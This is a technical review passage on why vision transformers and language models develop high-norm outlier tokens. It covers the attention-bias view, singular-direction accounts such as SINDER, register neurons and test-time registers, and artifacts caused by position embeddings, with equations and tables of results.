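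This is the strongest evidence for the bias view in a vision transformer. Unlike the experiment on CLIP ViT-L, this one replaces everything that the outliers contribute to attention, including whatever their smaller coordinates contain, and it does so in a network trained without registers. The worked example suggests that accuracy drops when the outliers are removed but not replaced because heads that relied on them spread their weight over ordinary patches and add unwanted mixtures to every token. A constant can evidently replace the outliers when OpenCLIP matches a whole image to a class name, but this again does not show that it could do so for every use of the features.

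### Small values, and one register against several

Attention to an outlier token can add a constant bias whatever the size of the token's value vector, but it adds almost nothing only if that vector is small. OpenCLIP's outliers may meet this condition, because the background spots in the model's key and query maps are missing from its value maps. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the outliers lie in the null space of the value projection, the set of vectors that this linear map sends to zero. A token could then have a very large component in that null space that adds nothing to its value vector but still produces a conspicuous key, because the key projection has a different null space.

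The observation is only qualitative. A smooth map shows that the outliers' value vectors don't stand out from those of other patches, but the map could look just as smooth if these vectors were of ordinary size and resembled those of the surrounding background. Jiang's group saw the same filtering in its own OpenCLIP maps, so it is probably not specific to one training run.

If outlier tokens only provide a bias for attention, a network should need just one of them. The appendix of *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* tests this in the last attention layer of DINOv2 ViT-L. Jiang's group moved the outliers onto one test-time register and computed the attention-weighted sum of register value vectors that every other token receives. Then they divided the neurons responsible for the outliers at random among two to five registers and compared the results by cosine similarity, which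 is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

| Test-time registers | Similarity to the update from one register |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.985 |

Even with five registers, the update turns by only about 10 degrees. This fits the bias view, but the support is limited because the comparison uses two updates for the same image and doesn't test whether the update is the same across images. An image-specific update would score just as high if dividing it among registers preserved its direction.

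Trained registers are less interchangeable. Jiang's group merged the four registers of a DINOv2 ViT-L into one by taking the value furthest from zero in each dimension. The cosine similarity between the updates was 0.834, an angle of about 33 degrees. Part of the gap may come from this crude merging, which produces a vector that the network itself never would. Still, the group concluded that trained registers may do more than hold large activations.

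### What a constant leaves unexplained

The probe scores are the main difficulty for this view, because a classifier could not recognize aircraft variants from a constant vector. Jiang's group, whose experiment strongly supports the bias view, also found that a probe on DINOv2 ViT-L could predict the ImageNet class from an outlier nearly as well as from [CLS]. Outliers must therefore contain information that varies with the image, even if the network classifies equally well without that information.

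The groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Darcet and colleagues probed whole tokens at the output of the network, while the evidence for constancy comes from a few extreme activations in earlier layers and from final classification accuracy. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that in DINOv2 ViT-L the massive activations are absent from the last layer's output, so a probe there would be applied to tokens that have already lost their large constant part.

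The view also doesn't explain why an image often has several outliers, even though a single token could supply the bias. It is unclear, too, why the network uses patches instead of [CLS], which is present in every image. Language models usually use the first word as the sink, and it is likewise present in every text. [CLS] may be a poor choice because its vector has to represent the image at the end of the network, but none of these experiments tests that.

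Attention weights must sum to one in every model with standard softmax attention, including DINO ViT-B, DINOv2 ViT-S and the MAE models, which have no comparable outliers. This constraint can explain why an outlier is useful once it exists, but not which networks develop one or in which direction its vector grows.

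## The view that outlier tokens follow from singular directions of the weights

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, tried to predict that direction from the trained weights of DINOv2. They first measured how similar the outlier tokens are in the last layer of ViT-g, using 500 random images from the ImageNet validation set. The outliers had a mean norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for normal patch tokens. Two outliers from the same image were 3.1 degrees apart on average, compared with 72.8 degrees for all pairs of patch tokens. They then averaged the outliers within each image, and the mean angle between these averages across images was 5.5 degrees.

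The group concluded that outlier tokens largely lack information about the input, whether local or global, contrary to what Darcet and colleagues had proposed. The angles alone don't fully support this conclusion, because very long vectors separated by a small angle can still contain some image-specific content. But a direction that hardly changes between images must come from something all the images share, and inside the network that can only be the learned parameters. It should therefore be possible to calculate the direction without showing the network any image.

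### Singular vectors and the power method

A matrix $M$ stretches some directions more than others. Of all input vectors of length 1, let $v_1$ be the one with the longest output:

$$Mv_1=\sigma_1u_1$$

The stretching factor $\sigma_1$ is the leading singular value, the input direction $v_1$ is the leading right singular vector, and the output direction $u_1$ is the leading left singular vector. Both vectors have length 1.

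The similarity of the outliers reminded Wang's group of the power method, which multiplies a vector by the same matrix repeatedly. Almost any starting vector turns towards one direction, and its length grows exponentially if the matrix stretches that direction by a factor above 1. Suppose tokens have only two coordinates, and every layer multiplies the first by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged. Ten layers then multiply the first coordinate by $1.5^{10}\approx 57.7$. The table shows the effect on vectors of length 1.

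| Starting angle from the first axis | Angle after ten layers | Length after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.0° | 40.8 |
| 80° | 5.6° | 10.1 |
| 89° | 44.8° | 1.4 |
| 90° | 90° | 1.0 |

The vectors that start at 45 and 80 degrees end up long and less than 5 degrees apart, much like the outlier tokens. A vector stays short only if it starts with almost no component along the first axis.

Here the input direction that the matrix stretches most is also the output direction, but in general the two differ. The matrix

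$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns (0, 1) into (10, 1) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged. Its leading right singular vector lies about 6 degrees from the second axis, and its leading left singular vector about 6 degrees from the first. A layer like this makes a vector ten times as long in one step. A long vector along $u_1$ can therefore come from repeated stretching, or from a single layer that responds to a quite different input direction.

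### Turning the layers into one matrix

Wang's group approximated a transformer layer by a matrix. Their main simplification was to assume that the input is a single token. Softmax over one score is always 1, so the token attends only to itself. The queries and keys therefore drop out of the calculation, leaving only the value and output projections.

Layer normalization is linear except for the division by the standard deviation, which the group left out. DINOv2 also multiplies each block's output by a learned factor per dimension. The attention block becomes

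$$\mathrm{Attention}(x)\approx A_4\big(A_3(A_2(A_1A_0x+b_1)+b_2)+b_3\big)=Ax+b,$$

where $A_0$ subtracts the mean of the coordinates, $A_1$ applies the scale of the normalization, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the value and output projections, $A_4$ applies the final factors, and the $b$ terms are biases.

The MLP of ViT-g is harder to approximate, because each hidden unit multiplies two functions of the token:

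$$h(x)=\mathrm{silu}(W_1x+c_1)\odot(W_2x+c_2)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The function $\mathrm{silu}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$, so the first factor works as a gate on the second. Wang's group computed $h$ for 100,000 random inputs and used least squares to find the matrix that best reproduces the outputs. Combining this matrix with the normalization, the output projection and the final factors gives $\mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx Cx+d$.

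Both blocks add their output to the token. With $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the whole layer is

$$x\mapsto (I+C)(I+A)x+f=Ex+f.$$

Multiplying the matrices of layers 0 to $i$ then gives

$$G_i=E_iE_{i-1}\cdots E_0.$$

Wang's group predicts that the outliers at layer $i$ point along the leading left singular vector of $G_i$, which they call the singular defect direction.

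### How well the prediction fits

The group compared its predictions with the average direction of the outliers in the 500 images, starting at layer 15 because clear outliers appear only after that layer.

The attention matrix alone gives a rough match. After layer 19, the leading left singular vector of $I+A$ is always less than 40 degrees from the measured direction. Two random directions in 1,536 dimensions are typically almost 89 degrees apart, so this is far from chance, though 40 degrees is still a large error. Using $I+C$ or $E$ gives similar results. The product $G_i$ matches much better, and after layer 20 its leading left singular vector is very close to the measured direction. From layer 15 to 19, where the outliers first become visible, $G_i$ still matches better than the single-layer matrices, but less closely than in later layers.

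For one image, the group also plotted the angles between the predicted direction and all the patch tokens. The outliers appear well away from the other tokens. A random direction gave a different pattern and could not pick out the outliers. This is a weak control, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything in a space this large. Still, a direction computed without any image can evidently identify the outliers in one. Instead of using a norm cutoff, the group's repair method takes the absolute cosine between each token and the predicted direction and flags tokens more than four standard deviations from the mean.

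If stretching produces the outliers, limiting it should weaken them. Wang's group tested this by capping the singular values of every linear layer's weight matrix at 2.0, 1.5 or 1.3. In the two example images, the outliers became fewer and their norms smaller as the cap was lowered, but when it was too low, the feature maps also seemed to lose their meaningful structure. The result agrees with the account, but the cap weakens every strongly stretched direction in the network, including those in the query and key matrices, which are not part of $G_i$. Reducing the stretch along the predicted direction alone would be a more specific test.

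The repair fine-tunes only the singular values, keeping the singular vectors fixed and leaving out the query and key matrices. At each step it adjusts about ten layers leading up to the first layer with outliers, and the training loss pulls each outlier towards a weighted average of its neighbours. Training stops once at least three quarters of recent images have fewer than three outliers in every layer. The singular values mostly shrank, with the largest changes in layers 5 to 25, and ImageNet accuracy barely changed. Adjusting singular values is therefore enough to remove most outliers. But the method had no other parameters to adjust, so its success does not show that large singular values caused the outliers.

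### The same map for every token

The main objection to this account is that $G_i$ acts on every token, yet only about 2% of the tokens in DINOv2 ViT-g become outliers. In the two-dimensional example, nearly every starting direction leads to a long vector. More dimensions delay this but don't prevent it. A random vector of length 1 in 1,536 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.026 along any given axis. If each layer stretched that axis by 1.5, ten layers would leave the vector 34 degrees from the axis with a length of 1.8. After twenty layers, it would be less than 1 degree from the axis with a length of 85, so most tokens would become outliers.

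A linear map can select patches by direction, since it lengthens a token more the closer the token points to the leading right singular vector of $G_i$. Patches of plain background might have an unusually large component along that vector, but *SINDER* does not test this. Even if they do, that would not explain why the norms in ViT-g form two separate groups. A linear map multiplies every token's component along the vector by the same factor, so it cannot split one continuous group into two. Either the tokens already differ sharply before the stretching begins, or the network contains something that works like a threshold.

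The account also doesn't predict which networks have outliers. Every weight matrix has a leading singular vector, including those in a DINO ViT-B, which has no outliers. The size of the leading singular value might distinguish networks with outliers from those without, but the analysis in *SINDER* covers only the giant DINOv2.

In a later paper, *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, the same group (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) traced the jump in norm in LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to the MLP of layer 2, where the average norm of the first token in a text rises from 3.49 to 932.25. The group linearized this MLP and computed its right singular vectors. When they fed these vectors one at a time through the real MLP, only the leading one made the norm explode.

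Just before this MLP, a token at the start of a text has a component of around 1.5 along that vector. When the same token comes second, its component is much smaller, unless it is one of the few tokens, such as the full stop, that also reach high norms later in a text. Removing the component eliminated the high-norm tokens, but the model then produced random text. This test gives much stronger causal evidence than the clamping test because it targets a single direction in a single layer.

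This view does not explain why some tokens have this component. Attention is part of the explanation for the first token but not for the full stop, whose norm still exploded after Wang and colleagues removed all the attention blocks. Images have no counterpart to either token, since one patch of sky may become an outlier while a nearly identical one does not. *SINDER* does not explain this difference, whereas *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* attributes it to a few neurons.

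The comparison with language models has limits. The group found no high-norm tokens in BERT and similar models, where each word can attend to words on both sides. It suspects that causal attention, which lets a word attend only to itself and earlier words, contributes to these tokens. Vision transformers develop outliers even though they don't use causal attention.

### What the linear approximation leaves out

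The division in layer normalization keeps a block's output from growing with the token's norm. A token that already points along the stretched direction therefore gains roughly the same amount in each layer instead of growing by the same factor. In the two-dimensional example, the first layer adds 0.5 to a component of 1. Ten equal additions would bring it to 6, rather than the 57.7 reached by multiplying by 1.5 in each layer.

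Leaving out the division also overstates how much the blocks change high-norm tokens. The matrix $I+A$ scales the attention block's contribution correctly only for a token whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is near zero, a token with a norm of 57.6 has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the approximation is reasonable for normal tokens. At a norm of 434 the standard deviation is about 11, and the attention block changes the token only about an eleventh as much as $A$ implies.

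The approximation also leaves out the other tokens, so it can't represent attention between patches or competition among them. Wang and colleagues point out that the single-token assumption is exact for the first token of a text in a model with causal attention, because that token can attend only to itself. The assumption is not exact for patches in a vision transformer, which can all attend to other tokens.

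Singular vectors also describe only the matrix, not the biases collected in $f$, which are another possible source of a direction shared by all images.

Finally, the linear fit to the MLP describes its average response to random inputs, which may not resemble real tokens. A hidden unit that stays near zero for almost every token and responds strongly to a few would barely affect this average, but such a unit could explain why outliers are rare. The predicted direction still fits well in the later layers, so these omissions probably affect the direction of the outliers less than how fast they grow and which patches they replace.

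### Growth across layers or in one

The close fit of $G_i$ does not establish that many layers contribute to the outliers, although the analogy with the power method suggests that they do. If one layer creates a long vector and the following layers leave it in the residual stream, the product of all the layers will keep pointing in the same direction. Wang and colleagues warn that the accumulated direction "may mislead us" about the role of intermediate layers, and for language models they examine each layer separately.

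In LLaMA2-7B, two layers have a leading left singular vector close to the direction of the high-norm tokens. Layer 2, at 6.05 degrees, creates these tokens. Layer 31 is closer, at 2.93 degrees, but it removes their high norm. The layers in between have large angles and barely change the tokens. A small angle therefore shows that a layer acts strongly along the outlier direction, but not whether it raises or lowers the outliers' norm.

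According to the same study, DINOv2's outliers grow gradually and change direction from layer to layer, whereas high-norm tokens from all layers of LLaMA2-7B are only 3.1 degrees apart on average. Many layers of DINOv2 ViT-g also have a leading singular vector close to the outlier direction. Repeated additions are therefore a more plausible cause of the outliers in DINOv2 than in LLaMA2-7B, though some of the best-matching layers could still limit the norm.

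*SiNGER* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) partially tests this view in another vision model, a supervised ViT-L whose outliers appear after layer 11. It linearizes only the MLP, by multiplying the two weight matrices and dropping the nonlinear function between them. It then measures how much of each patch token lies along the input directions that the resulting matrix stretches most and least. Higher-norm tokens were closer to the directions that the matrix maps almost to zero at layer 17, but closer to those it amplifies at layer 23, the last layer.

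If the MLP of every layer kept stretching the outliers, layer 17 should have shown the opposite. The result suggests instead that earlier layers create a vector, which the residual stream then carries along. It does not rule out further growth through attention, which the approximation omits. The measure also can't show whether the MLP of layer 23 adds to the outliers or works against them, as layer 31 does in LLaMA2-7B.

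Yu and colleagues had left attention out because of a separate measurement on 5,000 ImageNet images. The second stage of the MLP amplified its input more than the first at both depths they examined, and they identified it as the main source of norm growth. This stage is the matrix that turns neuron activations into an update to the token. But the measurement averages over all patches, so it mostly reflects ordinary tokens and cannot show which neurons, if any, are specific to the outliers.

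## The view that a few neurons create the outliers

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* identifies neurons that are specific to the outliers. Jiang, Dravid, Efros and Gandelsman searched mainly in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers and about 37,000 MLP neurons, and found ten whose activations determine which patches become outliers. By editing these activations while the network processed an image, they moved the outliers to patches they chose.

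A neuron can also apply a threshold, which a linear map cannot do. This model's neurons use GELU, a nonlinear function whose output stays near zero for negative inputs and is close to the input when the input is large and positive. A neuron can therefore be almost inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few.

### Where the norm jumps

The group ran 1,000 ImageNet images through OpenCLIP and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention block and every MLP. On average, this norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6. The group also recorded the largest attention weight from [CLS] to any patch in any head, which rose just after the norms did. So the outliers can't result from concentrated [CLS] attention, although this measurement does not cover attention between patches.

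The group then examined the MLP of layer 6. For each neuron, they averaged the activation on the highest-norm patch of each image, then did the same for a randomly chosen patch that was not an outlier. On ordinary patches, the averages were spread fairly symmetrically. On outliers, most were near zero, except for fewer than ten neurons, whose activations were consistently high.

The group then plotted the activations of three of these neurons over the image grid. The neurons were active on all the outliers, not just the largest, and on almost nothing else. Their active spots moved with the outliers from image to image, so the neurons were not tied to particular grid positions.

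Some neurons in earlier layers had matching maps too, even though no patch had a high norm yet. So the future outliers must differ from other patches before their norms rise. Editing neurons in layer 5 or below also changed the activations in layer 6, which shows that the earlier neurons influence the later ones.

The same sequence occurred later in DINOv2 ViT-L, which has 24 layers. The norms jumped at the MLP of layer 17, and attention sinks appeared soon after. Fewer than 25 neurons in that MLP had consistently high activations on the top outlier. The group identified the outliers by their norms at layer 22 because the largest norms drop in the last layer, which makes them harder to distinguish from normal ones.

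### The search algorithm

To find such neurons automatically, the group first marks the outlier positions in each image with a norm cutoff. It then averages every neuron's activation over those positions and over images:

$$\bar a_{\ell,n}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i}a_{\ell,n}(I_i,p)$$

Here $a_{\ell,n}(I_i,p)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ on patch $p$ of image $I_i$, $O_i$ is the set of outlier positions in that image, and $M$ is the number of images. Dividing by $|O_i|$ weights every image equally, regardless of how many outliers it has. The neurons with the highest averages are the register neurons.

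| Setting | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers searched | 0 to 5 | 0 to 17 |
| Norm cutoff for outliers | 75 | 150 |
| Neurons selected | 10 | 45 |

The group chose the number of neurons in advance, so the last row does not show that DINOv2 has 4.5 times as many register neurons. All 45 are in layers 12 to 17 because the group did not need to edit any earlier layer.

The OpenCLIP search stops one layer before the norms jump, so the ten selected neurons can't include the layer 6 neurons that the group first noticed. The selected neurons seem to work at least partly by changing a token in a way that activates those layer 6 neurons. The DINOv2 search includes the layer where the norms jump.

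The score doesn't account for activations on ordinary patches, so a neuron that was high everywhere would rank as well as one specific to outliers. It also doesn't account for how much a neuron adds to the token. In a network with gated MLPs, such as DINOv2 ViT-g, activations can also be large and negative, which this average would miss. The search is therefore best seen as a way to find candidate neurons, and the evidence that they matter comes from editing them.

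### Moving an outlier

The edit leaves all the network's weights unchanged. For each register neuron, the group finds the highest activation on any token in the image. It copies that value to every patch in a chosen set $T$ and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else:

$$a'_n(p)=\begin{cases}\max_q a_n(q) & \text{if } p\in T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a neuron's activations on four patches are 0.1, 9, 0 and 7. The second and fourth patches are then probably outliers. To move the outliers to the first patch, the researchers change the activations to 9, 0, 0 and 0, then run the rest of the network as usual.

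The group tested this by choosing a random target patch in each image and measuring norms and [CLS] attention in the last layer. In both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the target patch had a high norm and received strong attention from [CLS], while the norms and attention of all other patches stayed low. With several targets, the outliers can form arbitrary patterns, such as a heart. The group also used the method to cover up text in images.

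Outliers usually appear on plain background, but a random target may well lie on a detailed object. The usual tendency must therefore come from whatever activates the register neurons, rather than from a requirement in later layers that an outlier patch be redundant.

The edit activates the neurons on the target patch and silences them elsewhere. Silencing alone also removes the outliers, but it lowers accuracy considerably. In OpenCLIP, high activations of these neurons are therefore necessary for the outliers and sufficient to create one on an arbitrary patch. The experiment does not show how high the activations need to be, because the edit always copies the highest value in the image.

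### Random neurons and the output weights

To test whether copying the activations of any ten neurons onto one patch would produce an outlier, the group repeated the experiment in OpenCLIP with random neurons, taking as many from each layer as there were register neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a random patch, but the patch did not acquire a high norm.

The random neurons in this control may have failed to raise the target's norm only because their activations are usually much lower than those of register neurons. The second control therefore gave each random neuron the highest activation of a corresponding register neuron, but the target's norm still stayed low.

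This result points to the neurons' output weights. Apart from a constant, an MLP adds

$$\sum_n a_n(p)\,w_n$$

to the token of patch $p$, where $w_n$ is the fixed output vector of neuron $n$. In the second control, the activations $a_n(p)$ are as high as those of the register neurons, so only the output vectors can explain why one set of neurons creates an outlier and the other does not.

The group plotted the absolute output weights of four register neurons and several random neurons from layer 5. The register neurons had unusually large weights in a few dimensions, and two of these, 408 and 579, recurred across neurons. The random neurons showed no such pattern.

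The overlap matters because contributions to the same dimension can add up. If ten neurons each have an activation of 5 and a weight of 1 in dimension 408, they add 50 to that coordinate. In a dimension where their weights are 0.05 with random signs, the contributions largely cancel, and the typical total is about 0.8 in magnitude. However, the plots show only absolute values, so we can't tell from them whether the large weights of different register neurons have the same sign.

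Register neurons are a simple explanation for why massive activations in vision transformers occur in the same few dimensions, whichever patch they fall on. A register neuron is active on different patches in different images, but its output weights fix the dimensions it writes to.

The controls don't separate the length of the output vectors from their direction. Register neurons might create outliers because they add longer vectors than other neurons, or because later layers respond strongly to the vectors' direction. The second explanation is plausible for OpenCLIP, where the selected neurons come before the jump in norm and affect the neurons of layer 6. Giving random neurons output vectors of the same length, but in other directions, would help distinguish the two.

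### Moving the outliers out of the image

Jiang's group also added a token, initially a vector of zeros, and moved the high activations onto it instead of onto a patch. For each register neuron, they set this token's activation to the highest value in the image and set the activations of all the image tokens to zero. They call the added token a test-time register because, unlike the registers of Darcet and colleagues, it needs no training.

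Layer normalization turns the token's initial zeros into the layer's learned shift, so the token has a query from the start and can collect value vectors from the image by attention before it receives these activations. Starting instead with the average patch token, or with a random vector that has the same mean and spread as the patch tokens, gave similar attention maps and probe scores.

With the test-time register, OpenCLIP's image patches had no outliers. The added token instead had the high norm and received the [CLS] token's attention. Moving the outliers to a random patch gave nearly identical results. In DINOv2, the edit also removed the bright background spots from the attention maps.

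High norms also appear in the registers when a network is trained with them, but trained and test-time registers may differ in detail. Darcet and colleagues noticed that the norms of trained registers appear to take a few distinct values, unlike those of the original outliers, and did not explain why. A test-time register takes its activations from the patches of the current image, whereas a trained register starts from the same learned vector for every image.

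Test-time registers also allow a cleaner comparison, because adding one leaves the original model's weights unchanged. A model trained with registers has different weights throughout, so any difference in performance could come from the separate training run. The table compares the three versions of DINOv2 ViT-L on tasks that need local detail.

| Version | LOST, VOC 2007 (higher is better) | Segmentation, ADE20k (higher is better) | Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) |
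|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 32.2 | 48.2 | 0.387 |
| One test-time register | 53.8 | 49.1 | 0.378 |
| Four trained registers | 56.2 | 49.1 | 0.382 |

The LOST result shows that object discovery failed on DINOv2 mainly because a few dozen neurons were active on the wrong tokens. Moving that activity closes 21.6 points of the 24-point gap to the model trained with registers. In OpenCLIP, the LOST score rose only from 30.8 to 30.9, which fits the fact that the outliers don't appear in OpenCLIP's value vectors.

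### What activates the neurons

These experiments explain how an active neuron creates an outlier, but not why the neuron is active on some patches of sky and not others. Jiang's group acknowledges that it examined only neurons and that attention layers or position embeddings may also contribute.

Attention is likely to be involved if the outliers depend on a patch's surroundings. An MLP processes each token separately, so a register neuron can respond only to information already in that token. It could detect a plain colour from the patch alone, but it could detect that the neighbouring patches look the same only if an earlier attention block had brought that information into the token.

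The group describes the role of register neurons as independent of the image and argues that researchers could not discover it by correlating activations with image features. This description fits the neurons' output, which always goes to the same dimensions, better than it fits their input. The neurons activate on particular patches in each image, so their activations must depend on something in the tokens. The group analysed the output weights but not the input weights, which determine what a token must contain to activate a neuron.

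The detailed analysis also covers only OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-L. The group applied the search to other CLIP models, including the image encoder of a LLaVA model, which combines images and text. In that encoder, the group selected 100 of roughly 100,000 neurons, and a test-time register removed the outliers without changing the average score of 46.2 on eight benchmarks. The group did not examine DeiT-III or the giant DINOv2. It also did not check whether networks without outliers, such as DINO ViT-B, lack these neurons or have them but never activate them strongly.

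### Single layers in language models

Research on language models has found a similar pattern and explained more about its cause. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations of several language models to the MLP of one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first token of a text has an ordinary norm until layer 7. The norm then jumps, and the residual stream carries the large values through the following layers. Attention sinks appear in layer 8, much as they follow the norm jump in OpenCLIP.

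The normalization before the MLP also contributes. At layer 7, the first token's vector is concentrated in dimensions that the normalization's learned scale enlarges, so the MLP receives a much larger vector for this token than for the others. Shi and colleagues still attribute the massive activation primarily to the MLP.

Sun and colleagues, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks introduce the extreme values. In Llama 2 7B, a single MLP introduces them, as Wang and colleagues also found, but in Qwen2.5 7B the MLPs of two successive layers contribute.

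They also worked out why only a few tokens are affected in Llama 2 7B. Its MLP multiplies two functions of the token, and for the tokens with massive activations, the output in an affected dimension $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalized token, $s$ is a direction that depends on the weights, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large factor. Doubling a token's component along $s$ thus quadruples the output. The affected dimensions share almost the same trigger direction $s$, so they become large together, and most tokens have too small a component along it to produce a noticeable effect. OpenCLIP's neurons have no second factor, so this formula doesn't carry over directly, but a neuron with GELU can also favour a few tokens strongly.

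Neuron 7890 in Llama-2-7B is a particularly close counterpart of a register neuron. It is one of several "super neurons" that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. Its input weights are unusually large, and its output weights are near zero except in a few dimensions, such as 2533. It is strongly active on the first token and almost inactive on the rest.

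Li and colleagues argue that this happens because the first token can attend only to itself. It therefore receives only its own value vector, while every later token receives an average of several, which varies less. To test this, they prevented the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token, and it became a new attention sink. The same happened when they increased the deviation of its attention output from the average value vector, but not when they multiplied the whole output by the same factor.

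As it stands, this explanation cannot account for the outliers in vision transformers, because every patch can attend to every other patch. A patch could still avoid most of the averaging if it attended mainly to itself. Sun and colleagues found that in language models, full stops and line breaks attend strongly to themselves in early layers and so come to resemble the first token. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether patches that later become outliers do the same.

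Experiments by Sun and colleagues also suggest that MLP neurons are not the only possible source of massive activations. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter language models with different blocks in place of the usual MLP and measured the largest activation.

| Design | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| Gated MLP (the usual design) | 3,818 |
| MLP with GELU | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 688 |
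| Attention layers only | 637 |

Both kinds of MLP produce most of the growth in one step, while linear layers and attention build up smaller values over many layers. If the same holds for images, neurons explain why the norms in OpenCLIP jump suddenly, but a network without such neurons could still develop large activations more slowly.

*Mind the Spike* provides the most direct evidence on what activates this mechanism for image tokens. It studied 25 systems that combine images and text, and in 10 of them, one block of the language model gave certain image tokens massive activations. The study computed the block's trigger direction from its weights and removed only the component along it from the input to the block's MLP. On unaltered images, this eliminated the massive activations in six of the ten systems and left the other image tokens nearly unchanged.

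In earlier layers, the affected image tokens attended strongly to a text token that already had a massive activation. Blocking that attention prevented the image tokens' own massive activations on 75 to 100% of images in nearly all the systems. The study excluded image tokens that already had extreme values when they left the vision transformer, so it does not explain those outliers. But researchers could apply the same two interventions, removing a trigger direction and blocking attention, to OpenCLIP to find out what activates its register neurons.

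## Which patches become outliers, and whether the causal accounts agree

Register neurons can respond only to something in a patch's token, and the obvious candidate is that the patch looks like its surroundings. Darcet and colleagues tested this in DINOv2 ViT-g by comparing each patch with its four direct neighbours. They took the vectors $e_p$ right after the patch embedding, before any attention, and computed the cosine similarity

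$$\cos(e_p,e_q)=\frac{e_p^\top e_q}{\|e_p\|\,\|e_q\|}$$

between a patch $p$ and its neighbour $q$. They plotted the results separately for patches that ended up with an output norm above 150 and for all others. The future outliers were very similar to their neighbours, and clearly more so than normal patches. Because the vectors come from before the first layer, this similarity is a property of the picture and can't be a consequence of the token's later growth.

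Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 ImageNet images. In DINOv2 ViT-g, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in areas with little local information. The plots for OpenCLIP ViT-B and DeiT3-M, a medium-sized DeiT-III model, looked much the same. In DINOv2 ViT-S, which has no real outliers, the pattern reversed, and normal patches resembled their neighbours more than the 2% with the highest norms did. The tendency to lie in plain areas therefore seems specific to real outliers, rather than common to the highest-norm tokens in any model.

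Plainness alone doesn't determine which patches become outliers. If 2% of all patches become outliers and low-information patches are 2.5 times as likely to, then about 5% of low-information patches become outliers and the other 95% stay normal. *Mind the Spike* gives an example from the language model inside a vision-language system, where two tokens come from the same sky. One decodes to the word "sky" and stays ordinary, while the other decodes to a repetitive pattern and later develops a massive activation. Both patches show plain background, but their tokens already differ before the activation appears.

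The link to plainness also depends on the architecture. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested two hierarchical transformers: Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, and PVT, which shrinks the grid of tokens in stages. In Swin-S, high-norm patches were only slightly more similar to their neighbours than other patches. In PVT-b2, the similarities were close to zero for both groups, even though the distribution of norms has two clear peaks. A linear probe identified the grid position of PVT-b2's high-norm tokens with 100% accuracy. This would happen if those tokens always fell on the same position, which is possible because the final grid has only 49 positions. If 2% of tokens are high-norm, that is about one per image.

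### Borders and stripes

In DINOv2, position has a weaker effect. Darcet and colleagues mapped how often the patch at each grid position exceeded the norm cutoff and found more outliers near the border than in the centre. They attribute this to people centring the object in photographs, which leaves background around it. If that is the whole explanation, outliers should not be more common near the border in images with the object at the edge, but they did not test this.

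The map of the official DINOv2 model also had vertical stripes, which the content of photographs can't explain. Darcet and colleagues traced them to the position embeddings. The model stores these as a 16 × 16 grid, which the training code shrinks to 7 × 7 for small image crops. The code uses bicubic interpolation, which computes each new value from the nearest four old ones along each axis. Without antialiasing, this range doesn't widen when the grid shrinks, so some old positions contribute little to the new values. In the common version of the formula, the fourth of 16 positions along an axis has a total weight of nearly 1 across the seven new values, and the fifth has about −0.15. Training on small crops thus updates some position embeddings much more than their neighbours.

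To check this explanation, Darcet and colleagues sent equal gradients backwards through the resizing step and got a similar striped pattern. Their own models, trained with antialiasing, had outliers but no stripes. Those models also differ from the official one in their training data, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, the similarity between the two striped patterns is good evidence that position embeddings affect which patches become outliers. Position embeddings do not seem to be why outliers exist, since the models without stripes also had outliers.

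### Artifacts from position embeddings

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, give position embeddings a much larger role, calling them the primary source of artifacts. They cite three observations. When they gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, so that patches differed only in their position embeddings, the output showed much the same noise pattern as for real images. A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings had no such pattern. In a video, the artifacts stayed in roughly the same places in the frame while the content changed.

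They therefore split the output of a vision transformer into three parts:

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x)\approx f(x)+g(E_{\mathrm{pos}})+h(x,E_{\mathrm{pos}})$$

Here $f$ depends only on the image content, $g$ only on the position embeddings $E_{\mathrm{pos}}$, and $h$ on both. They estimated these terms from many crops and flips of one image. When the crop changes, $f$ moves with the image content while $g$ stays fixed to the patch grid.

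The group used the maximal information coefficient, which ranges from 0 (no dependence) to 1, to measure how strongly the features depend on grid position.

| Features measured | CLIP | DeiT-III | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Estimated content part $f$ | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Estimated artifact part $g$ | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

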